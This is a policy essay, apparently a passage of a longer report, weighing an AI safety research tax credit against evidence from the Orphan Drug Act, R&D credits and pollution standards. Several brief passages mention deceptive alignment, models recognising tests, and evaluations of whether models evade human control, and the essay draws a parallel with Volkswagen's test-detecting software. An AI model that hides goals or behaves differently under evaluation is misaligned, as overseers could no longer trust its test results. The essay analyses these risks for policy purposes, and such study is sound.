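Companies had neglected rare diseases because too few patients would buy the drugs. Congress originally asked a company to show that it could not expect to recover its costs from American sales. This was hard to prove, so in 1984 Congress added a simpler test, under which any disease affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country qualifies. Healthcare Law Insights' *Orphan Drug Act* lists the main benefits as grants for clinical trials, a tax credit of 50 percent of clinical testing costs, and seven years of exclusive rights to sell the drug for that disease.

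Arbel emphasises the credit, but drug companies seem to value exclusivity more. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* reports that companies most often name exclusivity as the most important incentive. It keeps competitors away even when the drug has no patent. The article also lists other incentives, including advice on designing trials and a waiver of application fees, worth about $1 million per application in 2008. A company could therefore get help with its costs before approval and a protected market afterwards.

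The 2017 tax law cut the credit from 50 to 25 percent but did not change the seven years of exclusivity. Before the cut, $10 million of clinical testing cost a profitable company $3.25 million after tax, because it received a $5 million credit and saved $1.75 million by deducting the other half at the 35 percent corporate rate. Afterwards, with a 25 percent credit and a 21 percent tax rate, the same testing cost about $5.9 million.

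This change could help separate the effect of the credit from that of exclusivity. If companies had mostly been responding to the credit, the number of new rare-disease trials should have fallen relative to trials for other diseases. But the same law let companies keep more of the profit from successful drugs, which partly offset the cut, and companies plan trials years in advance, so any drop might be small or delayed. An analyst would have to follow new trials for several years and compare them with trials that never qualified for the credit.

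### How much new research, and for which diseases?

The best-known estimate comes from *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008). Yin examined how the Act affected the flow of new clinical drug trials for a large set of rare diseases. He estimates that it raised the annual number of new trials for long-established rare diseases by an average of 69 percent (quoted in Pacific Research Institute, 2017).

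That is a large response. As a rough calculation, suppose companies would have started 100 trials a year without the Act and started 169 with it. If all the trials cost the same and qualified for the credit, about 41 percent of the subsidised research would not have happened without the Act. A 50 percent credit would then cost the government about $1.22 for every dollar of additional research. The policy's full cost would be higher, since exclusivity keeps drug prices up and probably caused part of the increase in trials.

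The Act's effect also varied with how rare the disease was. For the more common rare diseases, it produced a lasting increase in new trials each year. For the rarest, Yin found only an increase in the stock of drugs, meaning that companies added some drugs but did not keep starting more trials each year. He explains that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but does not increase revenue, so it seems to have less effect where there is little revenue to earn.

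The five safety projects show a similar pattern. Under a 25 percent credit, the firm funds everything except E. Doubling the rate to 50 percent lowers the firm's cost for E from $7.5 million to $5 million, but E is worth only $4 million to the firm. The higher rate therefore adds no research, while the government's bill rises from $10 million to $20 million. If Yin's finding carries over to AI, a safety credit would most increase research with some commercial value and least increase research that mainly protects people outside the firm.

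In a second study, published in 2009, Yin examined companies that divided common diseases into narrower subtypes. A treatment for one genetic form of a common cancer, for example, might have fewer than 200,000 potential patients. He found that such subdivisions accounted for about half of the research response to the Act. Some of this research was valuable, since narrower groups can lead to better-targeted treatments. Congress had passed the law to help patients with neglected diseases, but part of the subsidy went to research near large existing markets.

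AI developers could divide their work in the same way. A company might split a programme to make its coding assistant more reliable into a "safety" part and a "product" part, and claim the credit on the safety part. If the company did no additional work, this would be worse than subdividing diseases.

Companies also found ways to profit from old drugs. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of commercial abuses of the law, counts at least 14 discontinued products that companies brought back as orphan drugs, and reports that 25 drugs in one group each had sales above $100 million in 2008. It suggests that companies should pay back subsidies for profitable drugs. Eyal-Cohen seems interested in a similar idea, since Eyal (2026) lists "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall" among her work in progress. Unlike recapture after a safety failure, this rule would make a developer repay the credit because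 its research turned out to be profitable. That would save money on projects like A but make commercially useful safety work less attractive.

### Who would do the job of the drug regulator?

Under the Orphan Drug Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designates a drug as an orphan drug, and the company can claim the tax credit only for testing done after the designation. The tax service checks the costs but does not have to decide which diseases are rare. Clinical testing is also fairly easy to separate from other spending, because each trial has a written protocol, a start date and its own patients.

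A safety credit could copy this arrangement. A developer would describe a project to a technical agency before starting it, and the tax service would grant the credit only for the costs of approved projects. The agency could publish a list of problems, such as how to find out whether a model would evade human control, and let developers choose the method. This would exclude most ordinary product work, but the agency would have to read many applications and could easily leave a new problem off its list.

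NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate to review applications for a safety credit, because it already has testing agreements with most frontier developers. But it has no criterion as simple as the 200,000-patient threshold for rare-disease drugs. The government has run into a similar difficulty with Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarking of AI and the selection of "trusted partners". A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that no criteria for a trusted partner have been established. It recommends that NIST publish some, and that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Those centres might also be able to review applications for the credit.

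The FDA's second job is to decide whether the research produced a drug that works. A company can claim the credit for a failed trial, but it gets exclusivity only if the FDA approves the drug, and rare-disease drugs have no separate approval pathway. Researchers can then estimate the drugs' effects on patients. Frank Lichtenberg compared death rates from rare and other diseases before and after the Act, and estimated that each additional orphan drug ultimately prevented 499 deaths, though the precision of that number is open to doubt.

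An AI certificate would rest on weaker evidence. Arbel wants it to cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while observed but has other goals. Such a model could pass a test because it recognised that it was being tested. Outside auditors could check whether a developer ran its evaluations properly and reported them honestly, but they could not guarantee that the model was safe. The research credit could begin without that guarantee, since it pays even for research that fails, but the buyer credit could not, because the government would be paying people to use a system because it was certified.

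Exclusivity is the hardest part to copy. When only one company may sell a drug, patients can still get it, although often at a high price. If only one AI developer could use a safety technique, every other developer's models would be less safe. Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest royalties, so that rivals could use the technique and its inventor would still earn something. Project D, the method for reading a model's inner workings, costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the firm, so it would break even with $2 million in royalties. But an inventor may struggle to collect royalties because it cannot see how its rivals train their models.

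For E, a set of tests with little commercial value, a payment for results would be simpler than a patent. A government purchase or prize of $6 million would cover the firm's loss without a tax credit, and is less than the $10 million the government gives up under the 25 percent credit, which does not fund E. But the agency would have to know that it wanted E and be able to tell good tests from bad ones before paying.

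## What general research tax credits show about new spending and relabelling

AI developers in the United States already get tax relief for research, whether or not it makes their systems safer. By 2018, 80 percent of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, gave companies extra tax relief for research, up from 40 percent in 2000. Economists have measured how much research these schemes add, and how much of the apparent increase comes from companies relabelling existing costs as research.

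### The relief that AI developers already receive

The general US research credit, in Section 41 of the tax code, is incremental. Under its simplified method, a company receives 14 percent of its qualifying spending above a baseline, which is half its average qualifying spending over the previous three years. A developer whose qualifying spending was $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion in successive years would have a baseline of about $1.2 billion in the fourth year and a credit of about $960 million, or 12 percent of that year's spending. A company with flat spending would get 7 percent. Both percentages are slightly too high, because companies that take the full credit have to reduce their deductions.

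Section 174A, which Congress enacted in July 2025, lets companies deduct domestic research costs in the year they incur them. Since 2022, companies had been spreading those costs over five years. For a profitable developer, a $10 million project now cuts the first year's tax bill by $2.1 million, compared with $210,000 under the old rule.

Neither provision distinguishes between projects that make a model more powerful and projects that make it safer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026), an article by two tax specialists, lists the four tests for the section 41 credit. The work must aim to improve a product's function, performance, reliability or quality. It must also rely on engineering, computer science or the natural sciences, address a technical uncertainty, and compare alternatives by experiment. Work on new ways to train a stronger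 model or to make a model refuse dangerous requests can pass all four tests.

Suppose this relief lowers the price of all research by 7 percent. A $10 million capability project and a $10 million safety project then cost $9.3 million each, so the developer has no new reason to choose the safety project. If both budgets grew by 10 percent, a developer spending $2 billion on capabilities and $100 million on safety would add $200 million to the first and $10 million to the second. An extra 25 percent credit for safety would make safety research cheaper relative to capability research, because the safety project would cost $6.8 million and the capability project would still cost $9.3 million.

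In practice, section 41 may slightly favour capability research. It excludes routine quality-control testing and social science research, which could rule out some standard pre-release evaluations and some studies of how people come to rely on chatbots. The work also has to relate to the company's own product or process. Basic research on deception in AI systems, meant to help every developer, is harder to fit under that rule than work on the company's next model.

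### How much research a credit adds

A credit's effect is hard to measure because companies that claim more also tend to be growing, so their research might have increased anyway. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by using a change in British rules. In August 2008, the UK government raised the asset limit for its more generous small-company scheme from €43 million to €86 million. Firms under the limit could deduct an extra 75 percent of their research costs, and larger firms an extra 30 percent. Small firms without profits could also take part of the benefit in cash.

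A firm with €85 million in assets is much like one with €87 million, so a sudden difference in research at the limit is probably due to the tax rules. The researchers compared 5,888 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million. They classified the firms by their assets in 2007, before most had any reason to adjust their size, and found no significant gap in research at the limit before the change.

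From 2009 to 2011, being just below the asset limit for the generous scheme raised a firm's research spending by about £60,000 a year, compared with an earlier average of £74,000. Some firms below the limit still failed the tests for sales or staff numbers. After adjusting for this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated that the scheme raised spending by about £171,000 a year, so research more than doubled.

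Relabelling could produce the same increase on a tax return. But patenting also rose by about 60 percent, although firms did not need patents to claim the relief. The extra patents included ones filed at the expensive European and American offices, so they were probably not just worthless filings. A drop in other spending at the limit would have suggested that firms were relabelling those costs as research, but the researchers looked for one and found none. These findings are good evidence that the credit paid for real work.

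Economists summarise such results as an elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its price falls by 1 percent. The British estimate is about 4, while most studies find between 1 and 2. The table applies different elasticities to a developer that spends $100 million on safety research and then receives a 25 percent credit on all of it.

| Elasticity | Safety spending with the credit ($m) | Cost to the government ($m) | New research per dollar of credit |
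|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 115 | 29 | $0.54 |
| 1 | 133 | 33 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 178 | 44 | $1.75 |
| 4 | 316 | 79 | $2.73 |

The firm with five safety projects doubled its spending in response to a 25 percent credit. This implies an elasticity of about 2.4, which is higher than in most studies.

The largest AI developers are probably less responsive than the British firms. In the 2023 version of their study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the large effects to firms that were short of money. The 2020 version found significant effects only in industries where firms typically hold little cash. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so an elasticity of 1 or less seems a safer guess for a developer like that, especially when chips are scarce. A small company that builds evaluations might respond much more.

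Two other British findings are more encouraging for a safety credit. The increase came mainly from firms that already did research, as frontier developers do. In small technical fields, the extra research also raised patenting at other firms working on similar technology. That rise was about 40 percent as large as the rise at the firm that did the research. Safety research is also a small field, though rivals can build only on what a developer publishes or accidentally reveals.

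A credit can also move research from one place to another. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson found that American states' research credits from 1981 to 2004 increased research within the state, but that nearly all of the increase came from other states. A US safety credit could likewise lead Google DeepMind to move a safety project from London to California, which would raise the American figures without adding to the world's total safety research.

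### Relabelled costs in China and Britain

China's InnoCom programme gave companies an unusually strong reason to relabel other spending as research. From 2008, a large company that reported research spending of at least 3 percent of its sales could qualify for a 15 percent tax rate instead of 25 percent. Medium-sized companies had to reach 4 percent and small ones 6 percent.

Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million. If it relabels 1 million yuan of office costs as research, it reaches the 3 percent threshold and saves 10 million yuan in tax.

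Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many companies reported research spending just above the thresholds. Chinese accounts list research as an administrative expense, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which suggests that companies had relabelled some of them as research. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled.

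A safety credit at a flat 25 percent would not create such a cliff, since relabelling another $1 million would earn only $250,000. But Chen and colleagues found that a threshold can work better than a flat credit when relabelling is easy, because fewer companies claim the benefit and officials can examine each one more closely. A safety credit limited to frontier developers would have this advantage even without a threshold, because there are so few of them, but a credit open to every AI start-up would not.

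HMRC, the UK tax authority, has a longer record of trying to measure the problem. It uses "error and fraud" for everything from honest mistakes to deliberate abuse. A common error is claiming for spending that was not part of a qualifying research project. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), a blog post on the official figures, gives the example of a claim that included footballers' wages.

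HMRC originally estimated that error and fraud cost £338 million in 2020–21. It then investigated a random sample of claims and raised the estimate to £1.13 billion, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). For the small-company scheme, which had been running for two decades, the estimated rate rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent of the money claimed.

The figures have since improved. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 17.6 percent in 2021–22 to 9.9 percent in 2022–23. In its annual report for 2025–26, HMRC puts the 2023–24 rate at 6.4 percent, or £493 million, with a range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. Its provisional estimate for 2025–26 is 5.3 percent, or £475 million. The National Audit Office, which audits the government's accounts, reports that its head still qualified his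 opinion on HMRC's spending, partly because of the research reliefs.

The estimated rate of error and fraud is 1.3 percent for large businesses and 11 percent for small ones, which suggests that a company like Alphabet would rarely make a plainly invalid claim. These rates are weaker evidence about relabelling under a safety credit. HMRC's caseworkers currently have to separate research from other spending, but a safety credit would require them to separate one kind of AI research from another, often done by the same people on the same chips. If the law defined safety research loosely, a developer could legally relabel a great deal of work, and estimates of error and fraud would not include it.

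### When the money goes into salaries

A company can spend more on research without getting more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending pays salaries. The number of scientists changes slowly, so when the US government spent more on research, much of the money went into higher pay. The effect was strongest in defence-related fields, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

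He studied direct government spending, but a tax credit could have the same effect if it makes companies compete for the same people. Suppose there are 100 experienced safety researchers, each paid $1 million, and nobody else can do their work. With a 25 percent credit, developers can bid salaries up to $1.33 million without increasing their own cost per researcher. Total spending then rises from $100 million to $133 million, as it would with an elasticity of 1. The government pays $33 million, but there are still only 100 researchers.

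The credit could reduce safety research outside the developers. Goolsbee found that higher wages also crowded out research at firms that received no federal money. Universities, non-profit evaluators and government testing bodies would also have to pay higher salaries, but they owe little or no corporate tax and might get nothing from the credit. If a developer hired an experienced evaluator away from one of them, it would report new safety research on its tax return even though the public had lost an independent tester.

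This example is deliberately extreme. Developers already employ many capability researchers, and some could move to safety work without years of training. Arbel wants the credit to encourage such moves. Part of the credit would pay for compute, and safety teams buy too little of it to push up its price. The credit would raise wages most for work that depends on a few experienced people, such as designing tests for deception, and least for work that mostly needs more engineers or chips. A government could limit the wage increases by funding training places for new safety researchers before the credit begins.

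### Would developers bother to disguise capability work?

Arbel says the most serious objection to a safety credit is that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. He still thinks it would be "economically irrational" for developers to scheme over a modest subsidy, especially if getting caught could damage their reputation.

He is probably right about new projects. Suppose a developer is considering a capability project that would cost $10 million, and could claim the 25 percent credit by presenting it as safety research. If the project is worth more than $10 million, the developer will fund it anyway. If it is worth less than $7.5 million, it would lose money even with the credit. Relabelling changes the decision only for projects in between. On a project worth $9 million, the developer would gain $1.5 million, but its researchers would have to keep up a false story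 about their work, and one of them might report it.

A developer can relabel existing work without a scheme of this kind. It has already approved the project, and the researchers carry on as before. The finance department only has to put the cost in a different category. The $25 million credit on $100 million of relabelled work would far exceed the salaries of the people who prepare the claim.

Penalties would not necessarily deter this. If the tax service rejected the claim, the developer would repay the $25 million and might owe a 20 percent penalty of $5 million. Ignoring interest and advisers' fees, it would still gain on average if the chance of rejection was below 83 percent. A developer with a reasonable argument that the work counted as safety research might avoid the penalty. The claim would also be unlikely to damage its reputation, because tax returns are confidential.

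Tax advisers already help companies describe software work in terms that suit the research credit. Bloomberg Government's article suggests treating a software bug as the failure of a hypothesis that AI-written code would work, so a ticket titled "Bug: Page crashes" might instead record a failed experiment with AI-generated code. The programmer does the same work under either title, though the new description can be fair, since tracking down an obscure fault may involve real experiments. A safety credit would give companies a similar reason to describe ordinary engineering as safety research.

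So Arbel's reply addresses the concern that developers would divert the subsidy into new capability projects, but not the more ordinary risk that they would claim it for work they already do. Much of this relabelling could also be sincere, because many projects serve both safety and capabilities.

Suppose a developer spends $50 million training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Without this training, the model would be less safe and much harder to sell. The developer could claim the credit on all $50 million, or only on the $4 million it spent on examples of dangerous requests. The smaller claim seems fairer, but it depends on estimating what the training would have cost without those examples.

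Even red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find harmful behaviour, can produce material that is later used to make models more capable. A developer might pay for 500 hacking tasks to find out whether its model could help criminals break into computer systems, then use the same tasks to train its next model to be better at hacking, or at programming generally. Checking the project's purpose at the start would not catch this, because the original claim would have been honest. The law could require the developer to repay the credit if it trained a more capable model on the tasks.

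Reliability work is even harder to classify. Preventing an AI agent from deleting a customer's files by mistake makes it both safer and more valuable. Developers do this work for both reasons, so their records can't separate one from the other. Congress would have to decide whether the credit should cover such work, perhaps at a lower rate.

### What an auditor could check

In *The SME R&D tax relief scheme*, the campaign group TaxWatch concludes from the British losses that governments should design reliefs to prevent abuse from the beginning. For a safety credit, this would mean deciding what records developers must keep before they can claim.

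Auditors could start with time records, since salaries are easy to verify. They could compare a researcher's timesheet with their meetings, code changes and reports. Weekly records are more convincing than a manager's estimate at the end of the year. The current credit treats an employee who spends at least 80 percent of their time on qualifying research as spending all of it that way. If a safety credit copied this rule, a researcher could spend one day a week on capabilities and the government would subsidise that day too.

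Compute logs can record who ran a job, on how many chips and for how long. They are harder to invent afterwards than a timesheet, but they usually do not record the job's purpose. To check this, an auditor could pick 200 jobs at random from those labelled as safety and ask a technical expert to examine the code and results. If 30 were ordinary product work, the tax service could reduce the compute part of the claim by 15 percent, or by more if those jobs were unusually large.

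To judge a project's purpose, the auditor could read what the developer wrote before the work began. If the budget request justified the project by higher sales and only the tax claim mentioned safety, that would suggest safety was not the purpose. Bloomberg Government recommends keeping discussions of code changes and notes on rejected designs, which would also help the auditor. Such records are most useful when staff wrote them to get the work done, and less so once advisers tell staff how to phrase them.

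An auditor could also use the method Chen and colleagues used in China. Suppose a developer's reported safety research rises by $100 million in the year the credit begins, while its reported spending on product reliability falls by $90 million. The developer has probably moved costs from one category to the other. For this check to work, the law would have to require developers to report all their research by category for at least a year before the credit started, and to keep the same categories afterwards.

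An independent expert could also certify that a finished project matched its description. China moved certification for InnoCom from local science offices to two national ministries and the tax authority, acting jointly. Since 2023, Britain has required companies to submit a form with additional information about their research, and HMRC attributes lower error rates partly to this form. But HMRC also notes that the error rate for small companies in 2023–24 was not statistically different from the year before, so the form's effect is still uncertain.

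These checks can limit relabelling, but even perfect records would not prove that the credit led to new spending. Whether it does depends on how the baseline is designed and which work is eligible.

A developer's payments to outside organisations are the easiest spending to audit. If it hires an independent organisation to test its model, there is a contract, an invoice and a second set of accounts, and the testers can confirm what they did. The existing research credit generally counts only 65 percent of payments to outside contractors but counts employees' wages in full. A safety credit that copied this rule would subsidise independent testing at a lower rate than the in-house work that is hardest to check.

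## How pollution standards induced research, and what kind

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, limits emissions from exhaust pipes and chimneys but does not require companies to do research. A company that cannot meet the limit with existing equipment has to find something better. It gains nothing by relabelling other spending as research, because research spending does not count towards compliance. Economists and historians have studied the law's effects for decades, so air pollution offers the best-documented evidence on whether binding standards lead companies to develop new technology.

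### Car limits that no carmaker could meet

In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent a year later. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term "technology forcing" for a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Congress wrote the limits and deadlines into the law because it was dissatisfied with earlier progress, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls.

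California had started with the opposite approach. In the early 1960s, it required a pollution control only after several developers had demonstrated one that worked at a reasonable cost. This protected carmakers from impossible demands, but gave them a reason not to demonstrate anything. In 1969, the largest carmakers settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the settlement barred them from sharing emissions research, which left regulators with little idea of what was possible.

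The engineer Eugene Houdry had already built a "catalytic muffler" by 1959, according to Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*. It passed exhaust gas over platinum, which turned carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. But car buyers showed little interest in cleaner exhaust, and the lead in petrol would have ruined the catalyst. The 1970 law gave companies a reason to solve the remaining problems, such as making a converter that lasted 50,000 miles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol.

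Ford warned that the law could halt car production, as Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026) recounts. Congress had allowed the EPA to postpone the limits by one year if a carmaker showed that it had tried in good faith and still lacked the technology. The agency refused in 1972, but a court made it reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits. Time magazine reported that General Motors and Ford objected even to those. After several more delays, the original hydrocarbon limit took effect for 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit for 1981 models. Congress loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

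The law's deadlines slipped by five years or more, but its interim limits were strict enough that almost all carmakers installed catalytic converters in 1975. Most moved to three-way converters, which also remove nitrogen oxides, between 1979 and 1981, according to a report for the California Air Resources Board. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that new American vehicles now emit over 99 percent less pollution per mile than new vehicles did in 1967, when federal standards began.

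Regulation was one of several causes. A case study for the US Department of Transportation traces the three-way converter to research in the 1950s, and attributes its adoption partly to cheaper components and carmakers' desire to defend their market share with better technology.

A strict limit does not always lead companies to develop and adopt new technology. In 1969, the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install airbags, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave argue that airbags were no more complex or expensive than catalytic converters, and attribute the different outcomes to politics and to how regulators carried out the two policies. Companies also have to believe that a regulator will enforce its rule. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a summary of earlier work by Gerard and Lave, which suggests that General Motors and Ford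 invested heavily in emissions research while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted the EPA would act.

### Patents for power-station scrubbers

Coal-fired power stations are a major source of sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas, usually by spraying the gas with a mixture of limestone and water. London power stations used scrubbers from 1926. In the United States, the federal government had funded research on the problem since 1955, but only three scrubbers were operating commercially at power plants in 1971.

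Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted US patents for controlling sulphur dioxide. Inventors filed at most four a year before 1970, when Congress required national air-quality standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

Taylor and colleagues also compared regulation with public research funding. In a broad set of patents, regulation explained 39 percent of the year-to-year variation and public funding 4 percent. In a narrower set that began in 1975, regulation explained 64 percent and public funding almost nothing.

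These percentages probably overstate the effect of regulation. The researchers marked the years in which they expected inventors to respond to a law or a serious bill, which gave them some freedom to choose years that matched the peaks in patenting. Research funding may also take many years to produce a patent. But the jump from four patents a year to at least 76 is hard to explain without the 1970 law.

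Taylor and colleagues warn against funding research and then waiting for the technology to mature before requiring anything. Arbel's plan for AI is close to this, since subsidised safety research would teach regulators what to require later. Fifteen years of public funding for scrubbers, without a firm national standard, produced very few patents. The comparison is imperfect, because the government funded research programmes rather than giving companies a tax credit, and the tax credit for rare-disease drugs probably helped increase private trials. But drug companies expected to sell their drugs, while power companies had no reason to buy scrubbers until the law required cleaner air.

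Public funding became more useful once the standards existed. The EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a plant in Kentucky, which were important in developing the design that most of the world now uses. Its funding peaked in 1975, when power companies were challenging the standards in court and the agency therefore wanted to prove that scrubbers worked. It also sponsored a regular conference where power companies, scrubber makers and academics exchanged practical knowledge. Experience then made scrubbers cheaper to run. Each time the total electricity generated by plants with limestone scrubbers doubled, operating costs fell by about 17 percent.

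Inventors even responded to rules that did not yet exist. Patenting peaked in 1988, and experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed attributed the peak to a serious attempt in Congress to pass a stricter law. Some of this work went into cheap "dry" scrubbers for older plants. But the law that Congress passed in 1990 made other ways to comply more attractive, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared. A government can therefore encourage research by making a future standard look likely, but companies may develop the wrong technology if they guess the standard's form wrong.

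### Cheaper scrubbers or cleaner air?

From the late 1970s, most new coal-fired plants had to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, or 70 percent if their emissions were already low. The rule's political purpose was to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal, because plants could meet the previous limits by burning low-sulphur coal instead. Now even plants burning low-sulphur coal needed a scrubber in practice, because nothing else could remove enough sulphur dioxide. Inventors largely abandoned methods of cleaning coal before burning it, because these removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur.

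In 1990, Congress replaced this requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could sell any they did not use. They were free to install a scrubber, change their coal or buy permits from another plant.

The change affected which inventions were worth buying. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber, and its current scrubber removes 90 percent. One invention would cut the scrubber's running costs by $400,000 a year. Another would raise removal to 95 percent, preventing another 5,000 tons of emissions a year. Under the old rule, the second invention is worth nothing to the plant. With permits at $100 a ton, it is worth $500,000 a year, more than the first.

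Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, tested this idea by matching patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers. He estimated how much new patents improved the scrubbers plants installed, measuring the effects four years after the patents were granted.

| | Before permits | With permits |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | 71 | 66 |
| Extra sulphur dioxide removed thanks to one year's patents (percentage points) | 0.02 | 1.58 |
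| Annual saving per scrubber from one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |
| New scrubbers that remove at least 95 percent | 17% | 73% |

Under the old rule, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but barely increased the share of pollution the scrubbers removed. About 44 percent of the scrubbers that plants installed under that rule removed exactly 90 percent of the pollution. After the rule changed, new patents both lowered costs and increased removal.

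The evidence on removal is weaker than it appears in the table. Only 26 of the scrubbers date from the permit period. Plants that could comply more cheaply by changing their coal did not need a scrubber, so those that still bought one may have had the most to gain from a very effective model. Popp also estimated the effect of newer patents using a measure that starts in 1990 and grows during the decade, so the estimate could include the effects of other changes over the same years.

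Taylor and colleagues reach a different conclusion about permits, noting that the best scrubbers already removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide by 1989 and that most improvements in cost and performance came before permits. The two accounts could both be right if inventors developed better scrubbers under the old rule, partly for customers abroad, while American plants had no reason to pay for more than 90 percent removal.

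Permits also did not increase total scrubber research. Low-sulphur coal had become cheaper after the government deregulated the railways, and switching fuels accounted for about 55 percent of the 1995 reduction in emissions. Permit prices fell to around $100 a ton, well below the $250 to $350 that analysts had predicted, so improving scrubbers was less profitable. Power companies and their customers got cleaner air at a lower price, but a technology-neutral standard can lead to less research than a prescriptive one if companies have an easier way to comply.

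### More spending, but not clearly more invention

Scrubbers are one technology, chosen partly because their history is unusually clear. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) looked across American manufacturing industries and found that when an industry's costs of complying with environmental rules rose, its research spending later rose too. But it found little evidence that the industry obtained more patents.

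One explanation is that compliance research produces little that is new. Another is that Jaffe and Palmer counted the wrong companies' patents. Taylor and colleagues object that Jaffe and Palmer treat the regulated companies as the inventors, when specialist suppliers do much of the inventing. If a power company buys a better scrubber, the patent probably belongs to the company that makes it.

Environmental research may also replace other research. Kneller and Manderson (2010) studied British manufacturing from 2000 to 2006 and found that pressure to reduce pollution increased environmental research but not total research. A manufacturer could lose a profitable new product as a result. In AI, some supporters of safety standards would be glad to see a developer move researchers from capabilities to safety, but less pleased if those researchers came from long-term safety research and moved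 to work that a regulator happened to require.

The broader literature is mixed on whether regulation encourages or stifles innovation. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a review by a Washington technology think tank, lists 12 conditions that affect the outcome. It advises regulators to find out whether the conditions they can't control are favourable, and to set long-term goals if they are. The National Academies give California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule as an example of overreach. The state had to scale it back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price.

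### Volkswagen and the official test

Volkswagen found a way to pass an emissions test without meeting the standard on the road. Its diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that detected an official test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Nearly half a million cars in the United States were affected, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service.

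The official test followed a fixed, public procedure, which made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. After accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would add checks designed to find such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

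Volkswagen avoided the cost of developing and running adequate emissions controls, and the public breathed the extra pollution. A standard is no safer from gaming than a subsidy when the company knows exactly how the regulator will test it. AI makes this harder because a model may behave differently under test even if no one at the developer intended it.

### Applying this to AI

A standard for AI could create a market for outside suppliers, as the Clean Air Act did for scrubber makers. Independent companies that sell evaluations or monitoring tools would profit from stricter rules, unlike most developers. But they would need enough access to developers' models to build useful products, whereas scrubber makers could learn most of what they needed from the chemistry of the exhaust gas.

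The scrubber evidence also suggests that developers would concentrate on lowering their cost of compliance. Suppose a law requires a fixed set of safety tests for every new model. In the earlier example with five safety projects, the law would make project C more valuable to the firm because that project would make automated testing cheaper. It would not make project E, the tests of whether a model would evade human control, more valuable unless it included those tests. Developers might halve the cost of the required tests without making their models any safer.

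The 1979 scrubber rule covered only new plants and major modifications to existing ones, so power companies had a reason to keep old plants running. An AI law that covered only newly trained models could likewise encourage developers to keep extending older, exempt models.

Technology forcing worked for cars and power stations when a crude version of the technology already existed. Houdry's muffler was eleven years old when Congress acted, and London's scrubbers were more than forty years old. A demanding standard might likewise improve the basic misuse filters and dangerous-capability tests that AI developers already have, but they have no comparable starting point for proving that a highly capable model has no hidden goals. A deadline for such proof might lead to a breakthrough, or to repeated postponements and a test that models can pass without being safe.

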